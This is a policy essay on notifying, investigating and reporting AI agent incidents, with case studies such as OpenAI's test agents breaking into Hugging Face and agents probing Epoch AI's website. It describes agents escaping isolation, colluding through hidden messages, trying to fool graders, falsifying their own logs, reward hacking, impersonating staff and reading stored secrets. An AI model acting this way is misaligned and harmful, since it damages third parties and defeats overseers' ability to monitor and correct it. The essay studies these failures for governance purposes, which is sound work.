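The email was quite a good report. In it, OpenAI described what the model had read and changed on the server, said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. The agency has a security centre that operates 24 hours a day, yet nobody saw the email until a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later.

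Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, so the Australian government caused some of the delay. A company that records only when it sent its notice will miss any delay after the notice arrives. The sender should ask for a reply, and telephone if none comes within a few hours.

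The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). A company and the organisation its agent broke into can avoid this worry by agreeing on a publication date in their first call.

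### Gemini

Google's case is harder to judge. Fischer and Presta criticise the company for waiting nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had got into three companies' systems, and for doing so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

The criticism is fair with regard to the public, but the delay matters much less if Google told the three companies on the first day than if they also learned of it from the newspaper. A public account should therefore include the date the developer notified each affected party, even if it doesn't name them. Anthropic's July report did this.

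When an outside laboratory runs the test, it may hold the logs while the developer holds the model, and each may expect the other to notify affected parties. Their contract should specify who does so and how soon each must tell the other about a suspected incident.

### An early notice or a complete one

OpenAI finished its investigation before telling Australia, and later apologised for the delay. Meanwhile, the flaw in the portal stayed open. Someone else could have used it during the 34 days between OpenAI documenting the incident and Services Australia confirming the vulnerability. A short warning on 12 August would have let the agency start work on the flaw, even if OpenAI couldn't list everything the agent had read.

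Early notice also protects evidence, because the affected organisation may delete its own logs on schedule if nobody tells it to keep them.

There is good reason to take time, though, because first accounts are often wrong about causes. In July, Anthropic called its three intrusions closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. By September its assessment was harsher. It had found two recurring problems in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. It considered these more serious than similar behaviour it had described before. A reader who saw only the July report would probably worry too much about the test environment and too little about the model.

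A thorough investigation can take months. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks for its independent review, with more time if needed. An investigation can also reveal what people most want to know. Albanese could reassure Medicare's patients partly because OpenAI had already looked for evidence that the agent had reached their records.

A developer also has to do some analysis before it sends any notice. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and warning someone about each of them would have been absurd. This leaves open how sure a developer should be before it sends a warning.

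Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that its agent broke into a company's server. A false alarm would cost the company $200 in staff time. A real break-in would cost it an average of $500 for each day the security hole stays open. Waiting 29 days to be certain would therefore cost the company an expected $3,625 (a quarter of $14,500) and save it an expected $150 (three-quarters of $200). With these figures, the developer should send a warning at once if the chance of a break-in is higher than about 1.4 per cent.

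That threshold is probably too low in practice. If every warning were just above it, companies would receive about 70 false alarms for each real break-in and would soon stop reading the warnings. But a developer that has documented an intrusion internally, as OpenAI had by 12 August, has far more evidence than any sensible threshold would require.

Most of the arguments for waiting apply to publication and to explaining the causes. They are much weaker against a private warning that separates what the developer knows from what it suspects and gives a date for the next update. Anthropic's handling of the July intrusions is a good example, even though its search was incomplete and its first assessment of the causes judged the models too leniently. It sent its warnings three days after identifying the intrusions. If it had waited until September for the fuller analysis, the affected companies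 would have gone at least another five weeks without knowing about the intrusions.

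## Investigating an incident: the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

A first warning can omit the cause, but someone has to establish it later. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best case to study, because both companies and a team of outside investigators published accounts. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

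### Who noticed, and when

These dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplies them with software | Nobody, apparently |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
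| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | On-call staff |
| 5–6 July | After the server crashes, staff find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it | OpenAI's security staff and the server software's maker |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out | Hugging Face |
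| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public |

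Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It had told law enforcement by 16 July, but it didn't know which model the attacker was using. It supposed that someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or downloaded an open-weight model.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the August report, however, the alert on 19 July concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The company describes this incident as separate from the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. While cleaning up, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' stored files. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI therefore learned of its part in the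 attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began, and only because agents had also attacked OpenAI.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A team had noticed unauthorised internet access in May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

### What OpenAI found

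OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to training. It searched millions of old runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training of the main model involved. This was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and earned a reward for doing so. Agents had also earned rewards for forcing their way past tools that didn't work.

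The test then gave the agents a reason to do it again. ExploitGym has 898 exercises, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work for longer.

Four safeguards failed or were missing:

- The agents had no direct internet connection, but the server that supplied their software gave them an indirect one. OpenAI closed one route when it rebuilt the server. Agents had found another by just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.
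- OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking for the test.
- OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on coding work inside the company and not on research tests.
- Staff who saw the warnings did not stop the tests for long. The managers responsible for incidents did not realise in early July that agents were cooperating, or why that mattered.

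Even after the final alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, staff did not begin shutting down the test until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

Under a rule OpenAI has since set for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting the problem, so on 19 July the rule would have meant a pause by about 1 p.m., more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets. It would also have meant a pause on 27 June, because that alert was real.

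OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be right, but the company built this monitoring knowing what it had to catch.

The report covers the people involved in much less detail than the machines. It doesn't explain why on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June, what became of the observation in May, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that the company had not disclosed some matters.

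### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, eight days after its announcement. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was working for METR on contract. The terms of their work were quite different from those of OpenAI's own staff:

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
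|---|---|---|
| Time | About five weeks | Six days on site, in three visits, with writing in between |
| Period covered | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, but almost entirely from 7 July |
| Material | Its own systems and logs, and millions of runs | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files; conversations with nine researchers |
| Questions | Whatever it chose | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |
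| Who could remove text | OpenAI | OpenAI, if the information was not already public |

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them found the place where others were leaving messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been reading the messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

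To pass an exercise, an agent had to retrieve a secret code as proof that it had broken into a practice program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. They didn't use the calculated codes because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They then spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and the attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about how the grader worked.

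OpenAI was not using such a grader. Any of these agents could have submitted the calculated code and received full marks, so the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that did. A developer should therefore not count on agents to report each other, at least if they are copies of the same model working on the same impossible exercise.

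The agents also learned to falsify their own records, and did so in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. They found no agent that had managed to change an older entry, but they could not rule out that they had missed a more careful forgery.

The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not explain why a large share of the agents, including all those they had identified as leading the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Something inside OpenAI probably ended those runs, but it is not in OpenAI's list of key events. Hugging Face may have had a much easier time on 13 July because those agents had stopped.

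### Where the two accounts differ

Both reports mainly blame the research model and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blame the impossible exercises. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive automatic graders and security checks, but almost never people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the outside investigators worked from OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI commented on their drafts and used their findings in its own report.

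Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about why the models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the models were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the grader mattered more, since many agents were already sure their exercise had no solution. If OpenAI is right, developers could prevent a repeat partly by keeping answers off the internet, but that would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and wanted to look honest.

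They also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent rewrote its log afterwards, which Wijk and colleagues also believe. Alternatively, OpenAI's monitors may use a different record. OpenAI should say which explanation is correct, because developers rely on these logs to detect the next incident.

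Comparing the reports also shows that some of OpenAI's past scores may have counted answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of its 898 exercises, or at least 269, cannot be solved as intended. OpenAI counts only 198 that no model has ever answered correctly. If the estimate is sound, models have correctly answered about 70 or more exercises that they can't have solved as intended.

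OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, but this is hard to accept because OpenAI also found that similar behaviour had been growing in training. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a news report that, a month later, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, though most were presumably much less serious.

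### Two accounts of a smaller incident

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a small firm that tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers that did not exist on the website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that they probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site on its own machines, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real site.

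Each organisation published its own account on the same day in November. Trajectory described its mistakes, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reported that the agents had accessed no private data. Epoch also proposed that testers get consent beforehand, watch their agents during the test, and report fully afterwards.

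Epoch and Trajectory could not easily have written each other's reports. Epoch would have seen what looked much like an ordinary attack, with no sign of the instruction never to give up or the absent manager. Trajectory could read its agents' logs, but readers would reasonably want Epoch itself to confirm that its private data was safe. As the tester, Trajectory also might not have said much about consent if its report had been the only one.

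Neely also argues that each side was more honest because it knew that the other would publish. This is plausible, although Neely accepts that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The check depends on the other side having noticed the intrusion. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, so they could not have contradicted a misleading account.

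### What makes an investigation credible

An investigator needs to see enough of the evidence to know what is missing. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which its staff had selected. During the second visit, the investigators tested whether these were enough. They looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

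For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple, openly stated search. The investigators could now trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. They also discovered the falsified records on this visit. If they had stopped after the first two days, the public might still believe that the transcripts were sound. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it had no obligation to do so.

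An investigator's independence depends partly on money. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. CrowdStrike, the security company that checked OpenAI's own findings, may have been just as rigorous as METR, but it was working for a client, and its role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who hope to be invited again are not entirely free to criticise.

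OpenAI had the right to remove text from the report, which could have made it worthless. The investigators therefore opened it with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Other investigators should do the same, because it lets readers judge how much the company's editing matters without seeing the removed text. OpenAI also limited them to 30 of the more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning in their private version. Their published report still includes far more of that reasoning than OpenAI's own report, which contains almost none.

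Investigating an incident like this takes unusual technical skill. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

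These assistants made mistakes and sometimes took the side of the agent they were reading about. One agent had sent Hugging Face a harmful file with an innocent label. The assistant that wrote this up did not say clearly that the label was deceptive, and a second assistant suggested this was less worrying because the other agents had approved. The investigators did not notice the assistants lying, but could not be sure they would have noticed. Having another developer's model check a sample of the work would be a sensible precaution.

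Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's evidence because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. Other companies would benefit from having such a model ready before an incident.

### By invitation or by right

An investigation by invitation can start quickly and get voluntary help from staff. Wijk and colleagues reached agreement and were in OpenAI's offices that evening. Staff explained how the data fitted together, although they were not obliged to help. An investigator with a court order might have received the same files from a lawyer without any explanation.

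But the company sets the limits of the investigation. The agreed questions left out whether the safeguards worked, how far the damage went, and how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The agreed dates left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Part of that attack came from a different research model related to Astra, OpenAI's next public model. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the attack, which may be the stage of the incident that matters most for future products.

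An investigator with a legal right of access, like the NTSB after an air crash, could have asked the on-call staff why they let the test continue. It could also have looked into accounts that seem to conflict. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage in July, while the outsiders understood that the switch to a new server had erased the agents' earlier messages. Both can be true if a copy survives, and such an investigator could request it and find out what it contains.

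GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of the more serious incidents. It argues that only a thorough investigation can establish why an AI system misbehaved, and that the voluntary investigations left important questions open because their scope was narrow. EU rules do not require an outside investigation even after a developer reports an incident, so a developer that expects embarrassing findings can choose not to invite outside investigators.

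GovAI adds two requirements that would make any investigation easier. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and there would have to be more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. The first would have helped METR, whose investigators had to reconstruct when each action took place because the transcripts did not show it. The second would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for a week who had attacked it.

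Transluce, a research organisation, looks for traces that AI agents leave on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* includes a case from October 2026 in which agents seem to have been searching historical newspapers in an odd way, with "model and operator unknown". Without the operator's logs, investigators cannot tell what the agents were trying to do. Ezell and colleagues make the same point about incident reporting in general, which relies mostly on public information and so lacks an agent's reasoning and browsing history.

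### Cost, secrecy and scarce investigators

The main objections to compulsory investigations are practical. The company under investigation donated the $400,000 of computing that METR used in six days. A public body would have to pay for its own computing or charge the developer. Twenty such investigations a year would cost $8 million, excluding salaries. That is a lot for a small agency, but not for an industry whose leading firms each have revenues in the billions, so a levy on developers would be reasonable.

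A better objection is that a full report might reveal how a developer trains its models, or describe a weakness that other companies have not yet fixed. OpenAI removed details about training and about how long its agents could run, and some of those details would have interested competitors. But this is a reason to restrict what investigators publish, not what they see. The law could let the developer propose cuts and have someone else decide on them, with a statement like METR's describing the kind of information removed.

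The shortage of investigators is the hardest problem to solve with money. Few people can do this work, and most of them probably work for AI developers or the handful of organisations that test their models. METR was also reviewing Anthropic's incidents at about the same time. Independent investigators could examine only a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of episodes.

The Hugging Face investigation took three people four weeks, or 12 weeks of work in total. If a law required 20 such investigations a year, they would take 240 weeks of work, or about five full-time jobs. Allowing for training, management and harder cases, an agency might need 15 or 20 staff. It could recruit some of them from the developers, provided they did not investigate their former employers.

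## Protecting those who report

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face intrusion was useful to other developers, and it would be just as useful to someone suing OpenAI. To win a negligence claim, that person would generally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. OpenAI wrote that in late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and that on-call staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June. A lawyer could argue from those facts that the company knew of the danger and had two weeks to stop the test before the break-in.

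The shop's full report on its $40 payment has the same weakness. The manager wrote that a working card had been in the test set-up since August. If the agent had instead charged 10,000 customers, their lawyer would ask why nobody had removed the card in three months. The first notice, which gave the cause as unknown, would help the lawyer much less.

American evidence law gives companies some protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The shop can therefore replace the card without admitting negligence. But many courts do not apply the rule to the investigation that led to a repair, so a jury might still read the manager's explanation of why the card was dangerous.

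A company can also have its lawyers run the investigation, because a court usually can't demand a client's communications with its lawyers. This privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. The company may lose the privilege by showing the findings to outsiders, so its lawyers have a good reason to advise against telling other developers what went wrong.

A company worried about lawsuits can also write less down. Michael Celone and colleagues argue that AI companies already do this, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). American courts increasingly apply product liability law to AI systems, and an EU directive now classes software as a product, so a root-cause analysis can help a plaintiff prove that the design was defective. Companies respond by producing too few of these analyses, which leaves their engineers and directors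 without the facts they need. Research on other industries, cited by Wei and Heim, suggests the same effect, though nobody seems to have measured it in AI.

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice are less free to withhold information about incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, their serious incident reports must include a timeline, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, and the developers must keep the documents for at least five years. A plaintiff who obtained these documents would have much of the material needed to build a case.

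### Other reasons to stay silent

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers this information can expect more scrutiny than a less cooperative rival. A useful report may also reveal trade secrets, such as how the developer trains its models.

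Deciding whether to disclose an incident is more complicated for a company that is selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. Bad news can lower a company's share price. But investors can sue if the offer documents leave out something important, and a company risks such a claim if it warns that its agents "could" escape when they already have. Securities law therefore gives a company some reason to disclose large incidents, but probably little reason to disclose near misses.

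Employees may not report an incident because they fear dismissal or a colleague's anger. At a company about to go public, they may also own shares that a report would make less valuable.

### What each protection covers

The simplest protection is confidentiality, a promise by the recipient not to pass the report on. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports about the internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. The office and the attorney general may still share incident reports with other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets and security. But Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, because the people best able to act on it may be in Washington.

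An exemption from public-records requests stops journalists and competitors from obtaining a report by asking the government for it. SB 53 gives this exemption to reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of internal use, and disclosures by employees. The exemption doesn't cover the copy in the developer's own files, which a plaintiff can demand during a lawsuit. A near miss is not a critical safety incident, so the exemption also may not cover voluntary reports of near misses, which developers have the least reason to file.

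Reports can't be fully de-identified if someone has to warn the victim, because a company needs to know whose agent entered its server, if only to ask for the logs. People also have to trust the recipient with the names. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* notes that under the proposed SAFE exchange, reports would go to the industry alliance, not an independent body. SAFE lists de-identification as a principle but has not yet put it into practice, and it offers no safe harbour.

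Limits on use in court deal most directly with the fear of lawsuits. SB 53 contains none, and it expressly preserves people's existing rights and remedies. Two other American laws show how such a limit could work:

- Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain that analysis or use it as evidence, and there is a narrow exception for crimes. Medical records and other original documents remain available. A patient with a sponge left inside can get the notes of the operation, but not the hospital's later discussion of why nobody counted the sponges.
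- The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 keeps the mandatory report out of court, along with any document created solely to prepare it. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing. In general, regulators can't punish a company using information that they obtained only from its report. Everything else stays open to plaintiffs.

Both laws protect the explanation of an incident but not the underlying facts. In the shop's case, a plaintiff could obtain the agent's log, the bank statement and the date when someone added the card, but not the manager's account of why nobody noticed.

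This compromise is fairer to patients than it would be to the victims of an AI agent. A patient knows which hospital performed the operation, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't know that anything had happened. A law that copied the compromise for AI would need to require developers to preserve their logs and notify the victims.

A third law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives companies partial immunity when they send information about cyber threats to the federal government by a set procedure. It lapsed temporarily in 2025, and its latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24. In November the White House's task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It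 will be hard to persuade them to set up routine reporting under a law that may soon expire.

### Reduced penalties

A government can also promise lighter penalties to companies that report promptly. American policy on this changed quickly in late 2026. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to shield AI companies from liability, telling them "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October the task force threatened companies that stayed silent. By November it was telling agencies that their old standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information, according to Emergent.

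A presidential memo followed in December. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), it gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and ease the liability of companies that make them. iNews24, citing Bloomberg, adds that the memo covers incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose. An official said companies would still be responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

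The memo offers limited protection. Emergent had described the November advice as 12 months of relief, but the memo gives agencies 12 months to act, so a company that reports in December may get no relief yet. A president can tell federal agencies how to use their discretion but can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Because the memo concerns cybersecurity, a developer whose model had filed a false police tip could not be sure that it applied.

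Bessent's refusal is consistent with the memo, because waiving a regulator's fine in return for a prompt report is a much smaller concession than granting a general shield.

### Protecting staff

California's SB 53 also protects some people who work for frontier developers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for making certain disclosures, or forbid those disclosures by contract. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

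The rules on proof favour the employee. An employee who sues over a dismissal only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The person who made the report gets a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for any report in which they are accused.

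The law has gaps in which employees it protects and to whom they may report. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who happened to see agents leaving messages for one another might not qualify. The permitted recipients do not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though the Office runs the reporting system.

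California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap, because it protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of law. But state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, so an employee who had revealed it to them would have struggled to point to a violation, and might have had to argue instead that the intrusion showed a danger of catastrophe. If California widened its definition of a reportable incident, it would also protect more of the employees who reveal incidents. The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former employees.

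### To report or to hide

Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million if it reports an incident. If it hides the incident, it has a 20 per cent chance of being found out and losing $30 million. Hiding the incident costs $6 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will hide it. The table shows how different changes affect that choice.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
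|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 20% × $30 million = $6 million | Hide |
| Add SB 53's maximum fine for one violation | $10 million | 20% × $31 million = $6.2 million | Hide |
| Raise the loss on discovery to $55 million | $10 million | 20% × $55 million = $11 million | Report |
| Add a separate 20% chance that an employee reveals it | $10 million | 36% × $30 million = $10.8 million | Report |
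| Protect the company from half the cost of reporting | $5 million | $6 million | Report |
| Combine smaller changes to all three | $8 million | 25% × $35 million = $8.75 million | Report |

If only one factor changes, it has to change a lot: the loss on discovery must exceed $50 million, the chance of discovery must exceed one in three, or protection must remove more than $4 million of the cost of reporting. SB 53's fine for failing to report makes little difference. Whistleblower protection can matter a great deal, because a company that can't rely on its staff to keep quiet is much less likely to keep an incident hidden. GovAI's proposals for preserving data and tracing agents to their operators would also make incidents harder to hide.

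Managers do not always do what is cheapest for the company. A manager who expects to leave before anyone finds out about an incident may hide it even when reporting it would cost the company less. Others would report it at a loss because they think it is right.

### Should a prompt report buy protection?

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. Unlike larger fines, protection also rewards a company for looking for incidents. A fine for hiding incidents affects only those the company knows about, and may discourage it from searching its old logs.

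The safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues suggest would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. This may mean only that nobody could sue a developer for filing a report or use the report against it, or it may mean that the developer would also be protected from liability for the incident it reported.

Critics worry most about the broad reading of a safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wants liability for severe harms to back up other rules, with no blanket safe harbour. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout complains that AI companies have already asked for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator of their own, and federal pre-emption of state laws. A safe harbour could look like another such request. Justin Philip Flores, replying to Accascina's article on CircleID,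 expected lawmakers and voters to be hard to persuade after so many containment failures.

The critics are right that protection can make companies careless. Suppose the company can halve its yearly chance of an incident, from 20 to 10 per cent, by spending $550,000 on a safeguard. At present the company hides its incidents, so each one costs it $6 million. The safeguard therefore saves an average of $600,000 a year and is worth buying. With the protection in the table, an incident costs $5 million, so the safeguard saves only $500,000 a year. The company then doesn't buy it, and the public gets more reports but also twice as many incidents.

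Limiting the safe harbour to companies that had the safeguard can correct this. A company without the safeguard will then go on hiding incidents, at an average cost of $1.2 million a year. With the safeguard and the protection, it would pay $1.05 million a year, including $550,000 for the safeguard, so it buys the safeguard and reports.

The exclusion has to cover more than recklessness and intentional wrongdoing. Otherwise, a court might call the missing safeguard ordinary carelessness, which would leave the company protected. An exclusion for anything "unreasonable" would be hard to predict. If the company saw a 25 per cent chance of losing its protection after it had reported, reporting would cost it $6.25 million on average, and it would again choose to hide the incident. A short list of required precautions, such as tamper-resistant logs and a tested way to stop an agent, would work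 better than either. The exclusion for recklessness and intent should remain, to cover conduct nobody thought to list.

GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, and someone to check that they do. This is a reasonable condition for protection, but if the repair costs the company over $1 million more than it would have spent anyway, hiding the failure again becomes cheaper than reporting it. The regulator could accept a restriction on the model's access as a temporary repair.

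A regulator can protect those who report without removing victims' right to compensation. Suppose the $10 million consists of $4 million in compensation to victims, $3 million in regulators' penalties, $2 million in lost business, and $1 million in legal fees and staff time. If the regulator waives its penalties and keeps the report confidential, the cost falls to $5 million and victims still receive their $4 million. Immunity from victims' claims alone would reduce the cost only to $6 million, which is no better than hiding the incident.

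However, victims who know about an incident may talk about it, and the company may then lose the $2 million of business anyway. If it does, reporting costs $7 million, and the company will report only if the chance of discovery is above 23 per cent. Even so, modestly improving detection seems a better way to close that gap than asking victims to pay for it.

A safe harbour is easiest to try with near misses, which usually have no victims and which companies can otherwise keep to themselves. It doesn't need to include immunity from competition law, because the members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange safety information under an agreement designed to comply with that law.

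Insurance could reward developers for disclosing incidents without giving them immunity. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned jointly by frontier developers, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each member could lose money from the others' mistakes. The insurer could refuse to pay for an incident that a member had hidden, as ordinary insurers often do when a customer reports a loss too late.

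## Sharing the lessons and checking that the system works

Legal protection may persuade people to file a report, but the report prevents nothing until someone changes something because of it. In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations, and would have needed a very large staff to search them for trends. An AI reporting office could easily end up with a database of reports that it doesn't have the staff to analyse.

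### From reports to lessons

Suppose the firm that sold the online shop its website-testing agent receives 60 reports in three months. The firm first sorts them by what happened and seems to have three problems, with 25 unwanted payments, 20 emails to real customers and 15 deleted records. When it then sorts them by cause, it finds that in 45 of the 60 the agent mistook a live page for a test page, so one repair could prevent most of the incidents.

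Public collections have rarely held enough information to sort incidents this way. Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared three of them in *Why We Need to Know More* and found that they tended to record the sector and location but not the causes, impacts or responses. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The cause was recorded as "distributional bias", a label that an engineer could not use to repair anything.

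Even the severity of an incident is hard to agree on. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports by cause, type of risk and severity. In a pilot study for the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts then discussed the incidents and settled on final ratings. Several models matched these final ratings at least as well as the experts had first matched each other, but the experts' initial agreement was low. A company that wants to compare severity between years should have the same people, or the same model with the same instructions, rate both years.

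Once the vendor knows the common cause, it can warn its other customers the same day that its agent may treat their live sites as test sites. It can also ask them to remove any working cards. Later, it can publish a fuller summary without customers' names, as the proposed SAFE exchange would do for the whole industry.

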